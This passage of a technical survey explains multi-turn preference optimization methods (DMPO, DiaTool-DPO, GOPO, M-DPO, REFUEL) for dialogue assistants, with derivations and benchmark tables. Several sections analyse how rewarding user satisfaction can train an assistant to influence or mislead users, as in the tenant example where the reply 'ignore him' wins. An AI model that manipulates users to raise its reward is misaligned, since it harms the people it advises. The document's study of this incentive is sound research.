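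The occupancy measure is the probability of drawing history $s$ together with message $a$ when one turn is drawn at random from the conversations a policy produces. Each turn is $\gamma$ times as likely to be drawn as the one before it, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The denominator of $w_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The idea of an occupancy penalty comes from imitation learning, where a model copies an expert. If the model has learned only which action to take in the expert's situations, it may act almost at random after its first mistake, and its errors then accumulate. The penalty also encourages actions that lead back to situations the expert would have been in.

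With this penalty the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^{\pi}}\, r(s,a) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(d^{\pi} \,\|\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big).$$

It has the same form as the original DPO objective, so the same algebra gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)} + \beta \log Z.$$

This $Z$ sums over all histories and messages together, so it is a single constant and no longer depends on $s$.

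A constant still cancels only if it appears equally often on both sides. In a discounted sum of rewards over $T$ turns, $\beta \log Z$ appears $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} = (1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ times. With $\gamma = 0.5$, that is 1.5 times for a two-turn conversation and 1.875 times for a four-turn one, so comparing the two leaves a difference of $0.375\,\beta \log Z$. Shi and colleagues divide each side's total by its own factor of $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, so the constant appears once on each side and cancels.

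With this length normalization, the Bradley–Terry model also assumes that judges compare weighted averages of the rewards instead of totals, so a conversation doesn't score higher just because it contains more good replies.

The last step removes the occupancy measures, which nobody can compute directly for a real environment. Both policies face the same environment, so its probabilities cancel from the ratio $d^{\pi_\theta}/d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. The logarithm of what remains at turn $t$ is $\ell_0 + \ell_1 + \dots + \ell_t$. (The printed formula in the paper stops at turn $t-1$, but the final loss follows only with turn $t$ in the sum.) Collecting the terms for each message gives

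$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \phi(t,T_w)\, \ell_t^w - \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \phi(t,T_l)\, \ell_t^l\Big), \qquad \phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

The result is ETO's loss with a weight on each turn.

### What the weights do in a conversation

For a conversation with four assistant messages, the weights are:

| Assistant message | ETO | DMPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | DMPO, $\gamma$ close to 1 |
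|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Third | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Discounting only partly explains the decline. The first message is part of every later history, so its log-ratio is counted at every turn, while the last message's is counted only once. Early messages therefore count for more even when $\gamma$ is close to 1. When $\gamma = 0$, only the first message counts, and DMPO becomes ordinary single-turn DPO.

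Both tenant conversations have four assistant messages. The checklist comes first in each, so it still cancels. With $\gamma = 0.5$, DMPO gives the reply about Friday about 64% of the remaining weight and the closing message 9%, whereas ETO would give each of the three messages a third. DMPO therefore penalizes a harmless goodbye at the end of a bad conversation less than ETO does.

Early messages can also influence the user most, because they affect everything the user later believes and asks. DMPO concentrates training on them regardless of what the judge rewards. If the tenant's satisfaction decides the winner, the conversation with "ignore him" wins, and DMPO gives that message more than twice the weight of the next one.

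However, the weights depend only on position. If the tenant had asked about Friday in her last message, the decisive reply would have had the smallest weight. When a conversation opens with small talk, the greeting gets the largest weight.

### An approximate solution

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the policy their formula describes may not exist. The occupancy measure treats the probability of each pair of history and message as if it could change independently, but each history contains the earlier ones, so their probabilities are linked.

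Suppose every conversation has exactly two turns and $\gamma$ is close to 1. Under any policy, half of all turns are then first turns and half are second turns. If first turns earn a reward of 0 and second turns a reward of 1, with $\beta = 1$, the formula for the best occupancy measure gives first turns 27% of the probability and second turns 73%, which no policy can achieve.

Shi and colleagues say that, in general, no loss function can rigorously optimize the reinforcement learning objective in multi-turn dynamic environments. They present DMPO as a good approximation that is exact in many cases. The constant $Z$ removes the leftover partition functions, but it relies on a problem whose solution may be unattainable.

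### How DMPO performed

Shi and colleagues used the same three environments as Song and colleagues, with expert trajectories as the winners. The losing trajectories came from a fine-tuned model, which often repeated actions or produced meaningless words. The researchers used these faulty trajectories as losers in the "noisy" setting and the remaining ones in the "clean" setting.

The noisy setting provides a direct comparison with plain DPO summed over turns. The scores are average rewards out of 1 over three runs. "Seen" tasks resemble those in training, and "unseen" tasks are new variations:

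| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 7B, DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 | **0.474** | 0.540 |
| Llama-2 7B, DMPO | **0.666** | **0.619** | **0.584** | 0.433 | **0.550** |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.629 | **0.745** | 0.883 |
| Mistral 7B, DMPO | **0.643** | **0.708** | **0.651** | 0.742 | **0.888** |

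DMPO won eight of the ten comparisons, by between 0.005 and 0.025. Plain DPO won both comparisons on seen ALFWorld tasks. With Mistral the difference was within the margin of error, but with Llama-2 it was 0.041, the largest difference in the table. The researchers tried ten values for DMPO's extra setting, $\gamma$, and this tuning may account for some of DMPO's small gains.

In the clean setting, which covered WebShop and ScienceWorld, DMPO with Llama-2 scored 0.701 on WebShop, 0.724 on seen ScienceWorld tasks and 0.617 on unseen ones. When the DMPO researchers ran ETO themselves, it scored 0.698, 0.685 and 0.611. But Song and colleagues originally reported ScienceWorld scores of 0.738 and 0.650 for ETO, which are higher than DMPO's, so the ranking on ScienceWorld depends on which run of ETO is used.

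The quality of the losing trajectories seems to matter more than the choice of loss function. Replacing noisy losing trajectories with clean ones raised DMPO's three scores by 0.035, 0.105 and 0.033, and each of these gains was larger than DMPO's largest gain over DPO.

The case for the new loss is strongest when losing trajectories are long. In one ScienceWorld experiment, Shi and colleagues divided the noisy losing trajectories into three groups by length, with the same number of pairs in each. Models trained with DPO got rapidly worse as the losing trajectories got longer, while models trained with DMPO continued to perform well.

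The weights help explain this. Suppose the winner has 5 turns and the loser has 50, most of them repetitive. Plain DPO adds up 5 log-ratios for the winner and 50 for the loser. With $\gamma = 0.5$, DMPO's weights add up to about 1.84 for the winner and 2.00 for the loser, so the repetitive turns at the end barely count. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the totals are 3 and 25.5, and much of the imbalance returns. On WebShop, smaller values of $\gamma$ worked best with noisy data and larger values with clean data.

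A later test outside the original three environments gave mixed results. In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied DMPO to a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks by typing terminal commands. They sampled two attempts in each of 602 practice environments and kept the pairs with different scores. The success rate rose from 4.78% to 6.10% on one benchmark and from 21.50% to 23.00% on another, but fell from 14.69% to 14.38% on a third. They did not train a model with plain DPO on the same pairs, so the gains can't be attributed to DMPO's weights. Kong and colleagues have also raised objections to DMPO, which are discussed with their own method.

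### DiaTool-DPO: learning when to ask

*DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues at the Korean technology company Kakao, 2025) applied trajectory-level pairs to dialogue with assistants that call software tools. Such an assistant has to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or explain that it has no suitable tool. A model with ordinary fine-tuning often guesses the missing information. For example, when a user asked to convert dollars to euros without giving an amount, it filled in 1,000.

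The researchers describe a dialogue as a path through five states:

1. The user has just made a request.
2. The assistant knows which tool it needs but lacks some required information.
3. It has everything it needs to call the tool.
4. It has called the tool and is waiting for the result.
5. It has the result and can report back.

If the user has supplied all the required information, the assistant should go straight from the first state to the third. If the amount is missing, it should pass through the second state and ask for it. If no tool fits the request, it should decline and stay in the first state.

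To make a losing trajectory, Jung and colleagues matched a request with the wrong path. For example, the losing assistant asks for information it already has, or invents an amount when it should ask. They started from an existing dataset of tool calls and used GPT-4 Turbo to remove information from requests and write the missing exchanges. In total, they built 16,794 pairs. The user's messages after the first request also differ between the winning and losing trajectories.

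These pairs have a built-in length bias. In the pairs that teach the model to ask, winners average 4.1 turns and losers 2.8. In the pairs about unsuitable requests, winners always take one turn and losers average 2.3. DMPO's weights don't fully remove the bias because they add up to more for longer trajectories. Jung and colleagues therefore divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its trajectory, so that every trajectory has a total weight of 1. They also subtract a fixed margin from the winner's lead, which keeps the loss high until the winner is well ahead.

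They tested Llama 3 8B on a Korean benchmark. "Asking" measures whether it asks for missing information, "declining" whether it turns down requests that no tool can meet, and "calling" whether it makes the correct tool call:

| Training | Asking | Declining | Calling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.639 | 0.826 | 0.843 |
| Further fine-tuning on the winners | 0.806 | 0.913 | 0.457 |
| DPO summed over turns | 0.806 | 0.870 | 0.857 |
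| With turn weights based on DMPO | 0.778 | 0.870 | 0.857 |
| With weights, normalization and margin | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.857 |

The second row shows that a model trained only to imitate the winning trajectories learns to ask questions but loses almost half its accuracy at calling tools. Training on pairs of winning and losing trajectories also teaches a model when a question is unnecessary.

The turn weights made no useful difference on their own. Jung and colleagues point out that the benchmark supplies the correct history at every turn, so an early mistake can't damage later replies. Their formula also leaves out the factor $\gamma^t$ from DMPO's weights. Without it, and with their setting of $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights for a four-turn conversation are 1, 0.93, 0.80 and 0.53, which fall much more slowly than DMPO's.

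The benchmark is also small. The scores for asking are all multiples of 1/36 and those for declining are all multiples of 1/23, which suggests the tests have 36 and 23 items. If so, asking improved by ten items and declining by only two. Each result comes from a single run, and the score for declining fell from 0.913 to 0.826 on one of the company's own models.

The labels in DiaTool-DPO don't depend on how the user reacts, so the model has no incentive to influence the user. A conversation that asks a necessary question is still preferred over one that invents an amount, even if the simulated user is annoyed by the question or pleased with the invented amount. This labeling works only because the request and the list of tools determine the correct path, which they don't for the tenant's question about Friday.

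### GOPO: choosing a strategy for customer service

In customer service, the conversation's aims may be the company's. *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. An "expert agent" reads the recent conversation and labels for the customer's intent and emotion, then selects a sequence of up to five skills from a fixed list. A "customer service agent" then writes a reply that must follow this plan.

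Goal-oriented preference optimization (GOPO) trains both models by reinforcement learning. Despite its name, it doesn't use the DPO loss or compare pairs of trajectories. The expert agent's reward measures how well its sequence of skills matches a reference sequence from a teacher, with the most credit for putting the teacher's first choice first. If the teacher lists three skills and the expert agent swaps the first two, the reward is about 0.84 out of 1. GPT-4 scores the written replies. The weight on the expert agent's reward increases over the conversation, so strategy counts more towards the end, whereas DMPO puts the most weight on the beginning.

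TSE, the main test score, is higher when a system matches the customer's requirements, delivers information and offers proactive guidance, and when it does each in fewer turns. On Mgshop, an internal test set, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GOPO scored 0.924, compared with 0.836 for fine-tuning and 0.858 for PPO. On MultiWOZ, a public benchmark, the advantage over PPO was much smaller, 0.754 against 0.750. A 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.948 on Mgshop, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.934. Removing the expert agent lowered the larger model's score only to 0.937 on Mgshop, but from 0.851 to 0.802 on another shop's data.

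Xu and colleagues say that the rewards reflect business outcomes, but the formulas don't include purchases or customer ratings. The expert agent learns to choose what the teacher would choose. If the teacher plans to reassure a hesitant customer and then recommend a product, the agent earns its reward for following that plan, whether or not the customer needs the product. The emotion label helps the agent choose a strategy, but the agent's reward doesn't measure whether the customer feels better afterwards.

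### How trajectory-level DPO relates to GRPO

Reinforcement learning can also use comparisons between trajectories. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same task from the current model and scores them. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. GRPO is an online method, meaning the model keeps generating new attempts as it learns, whereas standard DPO can work from a fixed set of pairs.

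*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that when a group has only two attempts, the comparison depends on which has the higher reward and not on how much higher it is. The same is true of a preference pair.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* extends the connection to larger groups. Suppose one attempt out of four succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433, so the success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure $-0.58$. Averaged over the group, the update is

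$$0.433 \times \big[\text{direction that favours the success} - \text{average direction that favours a failure}\big].$$

This is the same as pairing the success with each failure and averaging the three comparisons. For any one pair, trajectory-level DPO pushes the model in the same direction but with a different weight, which shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. The theorem assumes rewards of 0 or 1 and leaves out clipping, which GRPO normally uses to limit the size of updates.

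Two methods that agree on each pair can still move the model in different directions overall if they weight many pairs differently. In the experiments, trajectory-level DPO scored 61.6% on Bamboogle, a test that requires combining facts from several searches, while a version of GRPO designed for multi-step agents scored 69.6%. Trajectory-level DPO also scored lower on the other three tests in that comparison. This may be because it used only the best and worst of each group of four attempts.

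Adding comparisons between similar steps in the two trajectories raised the Bamboogle score to 76.0%. These steps follow similar but not identical histories, so their partition functions cancel only approximately. The improvement suggests that finer labels can be worth some loss of mathematical exactness.

Standard GRPO, like trajectory-level DPO, assigns credit to a whole dialogue rather than to individual turns. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) applies it to dialogues in which an assistant can ask what an ambiguous reference means. If one attempt contains a useful question and a redundant one, both get the same advantage. If all four attempts in a group earn the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

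### Long failures and short successes

The length problem that Shi and colleagues found in DPO also affects online training. Many training programs split a trajectory into separate turns and then average over all the tokens, so longer trajectories get more weight. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld in which one attempt succeeds after 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, and another fails after 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. The failure gets almost 80% of the total weight.

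Their remedy counts each outcome once and gives every trajectory equal weight. In ALFWorld, where failures often continue to the 50-turn limit, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 73.4% to 82.8% and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 74.2% to 81.2%. Equal weighting alone added only about 3 points for each model, and counting each outcome once without equal weighting made both models worse. In WebShop, where successes and failures are closer in length, the full method raised the smaller model's success rate from 65.6% to 70.3% but lowered the larger one's from 64.8% to 57.0%.

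*PlanPO* (2026), by contrast, deliberately uses length as a signal. Among successful attempts at the same task, it gives shorter ones a higher reward. It doesn't adjust the reward for failed attempts by length, so training doesn't favor failing quickly.

The length of a conversation isn't consistently related to its quality. A failed conversation may be short because an angry user left after two messages, or very long because a confused user kept asking questions. Rewarding short successes makes sense when extra steps are wasted searches, but a tenant who needs to know her rights may be better off if the assistant takes an extra turn to ask about written notice.

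## Why unpredictable user replies bias the whole-conversation loss, and how REFUEL responds

A user may answer the same message warmly one day and curtly the next, so the rest of the conversation may go better or worse for reasons unrelated to what the assistant wrote. ETO's loss adds up log-ratios over a whole conversation without accounting for this variation. Xiong and colleagues derived the missing term.

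### Splitting a conversation's score into three parts

Let $u$ be the score of a finished conversation, which can depend on anything in the transcript. The objective is the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy at every turn. The turns are numbered 1 to $T$, and the derivation works backwards from turn $T$.

At the last turn the history is settled, so the problem is the same as for a single reply. The original DPO algebra gives

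$$u = \beta\,\ell_T + V(s_T), \qquad V(s_T) = \beta \log Z(s_T),$$

where $\ell_T$ is the log-ratio of the best policy's last message. $V(s)$ is the value of a history, meaning the score that the best policy can expect from there on, minus the penalties it still has to pay.

An earlier message doesn't end the conversation. Its worth is the value of the next history, averaged over the replies the user might give. The same algebra then gives, for every turn before the last,

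$$\mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big] = \beta\,\ell_t + V(s_t).$$

Adding up the equations for all turns gives

$$u = \underbrace{\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t}_{A} \;+\; \underbrace{V(s_1)}_{B} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \Big( V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big] \Big)}_{C}.$$

Term $A$ is the sum of log-ratios in ETO's loss. Term $B$ is the value of the opening prompt, which the winner and loser share, so it cancels. Term $C$ compares the user's actual replies with the average reply at each point. It is positive if the replies left the conversation in a better position than expected and negative if they left it in a worse one.

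The whole-conversation loss treats the difference in scores as the difference in $A$ alone, which is correct only when the winner and loser have the same $C$.

Leaving the user's words out of the loss doesn't solve the problem. The probability of each user reply is the same under the policy and the reference policy, so it cancels from the ratio of their trajectory probabilities. Putting those ratios straight into the DPO formula gives the sum in $A$. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) uses a loss of this form, computed only on the agent's own tokens. Excluding the environment's text is correct, but a lucky reply still raises the score $u$, and no term in $A$ accounts for it.

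### M-DPO and M-KTO: when the environment is predictable

Xiong and colleagues were training models to solve mathematics problems by writing code. A program's output follows from the program, so the actual response is always the average response and $C$ is zero. In that setting the whole-conversation loss is exact, and they call it multi-turn DPO (M-DPO). It is the same formula as ETO's, now with a derivation and a condition for its use. (The printed version has the winner and loser the wrong way round.)

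They also derived M-KTO, which needs no pairs. It is based on KTO, which trains on outputs individually labeled as desirable or undesirable, and it uses the summed log-ratio $A$ as the implicit reward of a trajectory.

In the experiments, a model could write code and read the result for up to six rounds. The researchers sampled 30 attempts at each problem, checked the final answers, and paired a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one. They repeated this for three iterations, each with about 15,000 to 20,000 problems that had attempts of both kinds. The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, followed by accuracy on the harder MATH benchmark:

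| Model | Fine-tuning only | DPO, interpreter's text included in the loss | M-DPO | M-KTO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 | 82.1 / 49.5 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 81.6 / 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 81.7 / 46.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 | 86.1 / 54.5 |

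M-DPO beat the version that included the interpreter's messages in the loss by 1.1 to 2.5 points in every comparison. M-DPO also replaced the reference policy with the latest model at each iteration. For Gemma 1.1, this mattered even more than excluding the interpreter's messages. Keeping the original reference throughout gave scores of only 79.9 and 48.0, because the penalty then held the model closer to its starting point.

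Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had already extended DPO to decision processes, but only those in which each action fully determines the next state. They penalize changes in occupancy measures, as DMPO does, but keep the condition, which DMPO drops, that an occupancy measure must belong to an actual policy. This condition adds an unknown number for every state. If the next state is certain, all of these numbers except the first cancel along a trajectory. Nika and colleagues leave more general decision processes as an open problem.

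When a person or another language model replaces the interpreter, $C$ isn't zero. Xiong and colleagues therefore call their loss biased in such conversations, where it can't lead to the optimal policy. They suggest training a second network to estimate the values, using it to estimate $C$, and adding the result to the loss as a margin that differs from pair to pair. They left this for future work, noting that it would make direct preference learning more closely resemble the reinforcement learning it was meant to replace.

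### A friendly reply and a curt one

Suppose the assistant asks the tenant whether she has received anything in writing. Her reply is equally likely to be friendly, leading to a history worth 8, or curt, leading to one worth 4. The average is 6, so $C$ is $+2$ after the friendly reply and $-2$ after the curt one.

When a friendly conversation is paired with a curt one that is otherwise equally good, their scores differ by 4, so the friendly one wins about 98% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. The assistant's question is the same in both, so its log-ratio cancels. Training can then fit the preference only by making the assistant's later messages more likely in the friendly conversation and less likely in the curt one, even though those messages didn't cause the difference in score.

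This does not average out over many pairs. Suppose the assistant can follow either reply with one of two messages, one of which always earns 2 points more. The reference policy chooses each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy chooses the better message about 88% of the time, whether the tenant was friendly or curt. Minimizing the whole-conversation loss on unlimited, correctly labelled pairs instead gives a policy that chooses it about 65% of the time after a friendly reply and 96% after a curt one.

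This happens because the probabilities of the two messages must add up to 1. After a friendly reply, the loss is lower if both messages have high log-ratios, but they can't both rise, so the best compromise is to stay close to the reference policy. After a curt reply, the loss is lower if both log-ratios are low, so the policy moves almost all the probability to one message. The model therefore learns too little from conversations that went well by chance and too much from those that went badly. Adding the true difference in $C$ to the winner's lead would restore 88% in both cases.

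The problem grows with the length of the conversation. In this example, a single user reply gives $C$ a standard deviation of 2, and four independent replies of the same kind give it a standard deviation of 4. The difference in $C$ between two such four-reply conversations has a standard deviation of about 5.7. Xiong and colleagues show more generally that, with probability at least 0.9, $C$ is no larger than four times the square root of the summed variances, which is 16 for four replies. A segment-level comparison, such as that of Kong and colleagues, starts from a shared history and covers fewer replies, so less of this variation can build up.

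### Luck and influence

Term $C$ measures luck, which is easy to confuse with the assistant's influence on the user. Suppose the assistant phrases its question more warmly, and the chance of a friendly reply rises from 50% to 75%. The average value is now $0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 4 = 7$ instead of 6. The extra point comes from the wording, so it belongs in $A$. Luck is the difference between the value of the actual reply and this new average, which is $+1$ for a friendly reply and $-3$ for a curt one. These differences still average zero, since $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$.

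Luck averages zero for any given message because its definition subtracts the average over replies to that message. If the assistant's wording changes the odds of different replies, it also changes that average, so none of the effect ends up in $C$.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) makes the same division for reinforcement learning in general. In its lottery example, two people choose their own numbers, but only one wins. Both choices had the same expected payoff, so the difference is luck. Pan and Schölkopf imagine a second agent, nature, which chooses the next state after each of the first agent's actions. The total reward is then the average reward from the starting state, plus the effect of the agent's actions (skill), plus the effect of nature's (luck). The luck term has the same form as $C$, without the penalty for drifting from a reference policy.

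In a conversation, the user is part of the assistant's environment. The tenant may be curt because she slept badly, which counts as luck if nothing in the conversation reveals it. If she is relieved because the assistant told her to ignore her landlord, her relief is largely the assistant's doing, so it counts as skill whether the advice helped or misled her.

*Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025), whose method chooses replies by planning several turns ahead, separates the same two difficulties: the user's response is random and outside the model's direct control, and each reply affects the later conversation and its possible rewards.

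### REFUEL: two continuations from one history

REFUEL, the method in *Regressing the Relative Future*, compares two replies to the same history, so it doesn't need to estimate $C$. In each iteration, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates a conversation with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. It then samples two independent replies, $a$ and $a'$, to the history $s$, and each version of the conversation continues separately to its end. A reward model gives the finished conversations the scores $R$ and $R'$.

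Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected final score if the policy sends $a$ and then continues as usual. The next policy should raise this expected score without moving far from the current one. By the same algebra as in DPO, the solution is proportional to $\pi_t(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $1/\eta$ plays the part of $\beta$. Solving for $Q$ and subtracting one reply from the other gives

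$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a' \mid s)}{\pi_t(a' \mid s)}\right].$$

The partition function depends only on $s$, so it cancels. Nobody knows the two values of $Q$, but $R$ and $R'$ equal them on average, so $R - R'$ is an unbiased estimate of their difference. REFUEL trains the new policy $\pi$ to predict it by minimizing

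$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a' \mid s)}{\pi_t(a' \mid s)}\right] - (R - R')\right)^2.$$

Random variation before the two versions of the conversation separate is common to both, so it cancels. Random variation afterwards makes individual scores noisy, but the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average, and the noise averages to zero. Since the loss covers only $a$ and $a'$, it can't reward or penalize a later message for the reply that came before it.

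For example, suppose reply $a$ leads to a final score of 8 or 4 with equal chance, and reply $a'$ to 7 or 3. The expected scores are 6 and 5, so the correct lead for $a$ is 1. The four possible score differences are 1, 5, $-3$ and 1, all equally likely, and their average is also 1.

A DPO loss on the same two replies would be less accurate. If a judge labels the finished conversations according to the Bradley–Terry model, $a$ wins about 63% of the time, and the lead that best fits this win rate is 0.51. The shared history prevents luck from distorting later messages, but a label records only which conversation won, so a lead of 5 raises the win rate little more than a lead of 3 does. REFUEL avoids this loss of information by using the actual scores.

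Unbiased estimates can still be inaccurate. In one case out of four here, the weaker reply appears 3 points better. REFUEL uses a single continuation for each reply, so it relies on many pairs.

### Covariate shift

The second problem REFUEL addresses is covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations a model trains on and those it meets in use. Preference datasets contain conversation histories written by an earlier model. Training teaches the policy to continue those histories, but in a real conversation it has to continue its own. If it starts writing shorter answers, for example, users will ask follow-up questions that rarely appear in the dataset. The mismatch tends to grow with each turn.

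REFUEL generates new histories with the current policy at each iteration, so the training conversations resemble those the policy will have. *Regressing the Relative Future* proves that if the regression predicts differences accurately on average, after enough iterations at least one of the resulting policies is nearly as good as any policy whose histories and replies the training data cover. The possible shortfall is proportional to the number of turns.

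REFUEL needs a simulated user mainly because a person who repeats a conversation from an earlier point still remembers the first version. A language model can easily restart from that point, since it needs only the partial transcript as input.

### Win rates by turn

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on conversations of up to five turns. The opening questions came from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, and Llama 3.1 70B simulated the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with those of the original Llama 3 8B on 500 test questions.

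They tested four ways of building DPO pairs:

- **Last turn, dataset replies:** both the history and the two replies come from the dataset.
- **Last turn, new replies:** the history comes from the dataset, but the current policy writes the replies.
- **Last turn, new history:** the current policy also writes the history, in conversation with the simulated user.
- **Any turn, dataset history:** the policy writes two replies at a random point in a dataset conversation and continues both to the end, and the final scores decide the winner.

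The table shows win rates in percent, with REFUEL after its second iteration:

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO, last turn, dataset replies | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO, last turn, new replies | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO, last turn, new history | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
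| DPO, any turn, dataset history | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| REFUEL | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

REFUEL was slightly worse than most of the DPO versions on the first turn but clearly better from the third turn on. It also overtook the much larger Llama 3.1 70B on the fourth and fifth turns, although the larger model's average was higher. With 500 conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 3.2-point difference on the fifth turn is only suggestive.

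Part of REFUEL's advantage over two of the DPO versions may come from the mix of conversation lengths. Only about 3% of the conversations in those two versions' training data had five turns, compared with 20% for REFUEL. The version with new histories had the same mix as REFUEL and still scored 6.2 points lower on the fifth turn.

Other baselines help explain the improvement. REBEL is a single-turn method with the same kind of regression loss as REFUEL. Replacing DPO with REBEL on the same kind of data raised the average from 53.7 to 54.2 with new histories at the last turn, and from 52.7 to 54.2 with dataset histories at any turn. REFUEL, which combines new histories with training at any turn, reached 56.6. The way the researchers built the histories therefore seems to have mattered more than the change from labels to scores. They didn't test DPO with new histories at any turn, which would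 have separated the two effects more cleanly.

Unlike M-DPO, none of these baselines applies the loss to every reply in a conversation. The experiment therefore shows that REFUEL works well, but not how much $C$ harms the whole-conversation loss.

The simulated user was also fairly simple. It was prompted to read the dialogue, pretend to be the user and say what question it would ask next. It had no hidden goal, mood or belief that the assistant could change, and it always had another question. The examples in the paper suggest that the model learned to build on earlier calculations, while the baselines often started from scratch.

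In a second experiment, the users' questions came from existing datasets, so the assistant's replies couldn't affect them. REFUEL still had the highest win rates, 82.8% on Anthropic's dialogue data and 79.6% on UltraInteract, compared with 80.2% and 73.4% for the best baselines. The gains must therefore come from writing replies that work better with the model's own later answers, or from training on conversation histories it generated itself.

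### Removing luck leaves influence in place

REFUEL trains the model on a reply's expected effect on the final score, and part of that effect may come through the user. For example, the warmer wording raised the chance of a friendly reply from 50% to 75%, which raises the expected value from 6 to 7. REFUEL's regression will estimate this difference of 1 and make the warmer wording more likely. Training therefore still takes into account how the assistant affects the tenant's mood, although her chance bad mood no longer affects the result.

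The same is true of "ignore him" if the reward model scores the tenant's satisfaction. Luck would have partly hidden that reply's advantage in a small dataset. A method that removes luck learns the influence more reliably, so the incentive to influence the user may have more effect in practice.

Correcting exactly for $C$ in M-DPO would have the same limitation. By definition, $C$ contains only the variation that the assistant didn't cause, so subtracting it leaves all of the assistant's influence in the comparison. Changing which kinds of influence the model learns requires changing the score.

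### Later training with unpredictable users

Estimating $C$ directly requires an estimate of the average value of the replies a user might have given. Pan and Schölkopf estimate skill and luck together by fitting both to observed rewards, requiring luck to average zero after each action. To apply this condition, they also train a model of how the environment responds. They tested the method on simplified Atari games. For a conversation, a simulated user could supply the possible replies, and a value network could score the resulting histories. But any error in that network would enter the preference loss as a false correction.

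Other recent methods use online reinforcement learning with simulated users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes real users as "stochastic, preference-driven, and underspecified" and traces a progression from cooperative simulated users to vague and emotional ones.

*MIMESIS* (2026) trains a language model to simulate users, then freezes it and trains the assistant in conversations with it. For each task, the assistant holds a group of complete conversations, and GRPO compares their rewards. The loss leaves out the user's words, as in M-DPO. Unpredictable user replies still affect each conversation's reward, but they do less harm than in a loss that fits preference labels. If every assistant message written after a friendly reply gets the same bonus, the bonus does not, on average, favour any of those messages over the others, provided they come from the current policy.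 The unpredictability then mainly adds noise, which larger groups reduce.

Finer comparisons would remove more of the noise, but conversations rarely return to exactly the same state. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) therefore has the agent write down, at each turn, what the task requires and what information is still missing, then groups turns with similar notes. It also reports that agents trained with part of each user reply hidden served unclear users no better than agents trained with complete replies.

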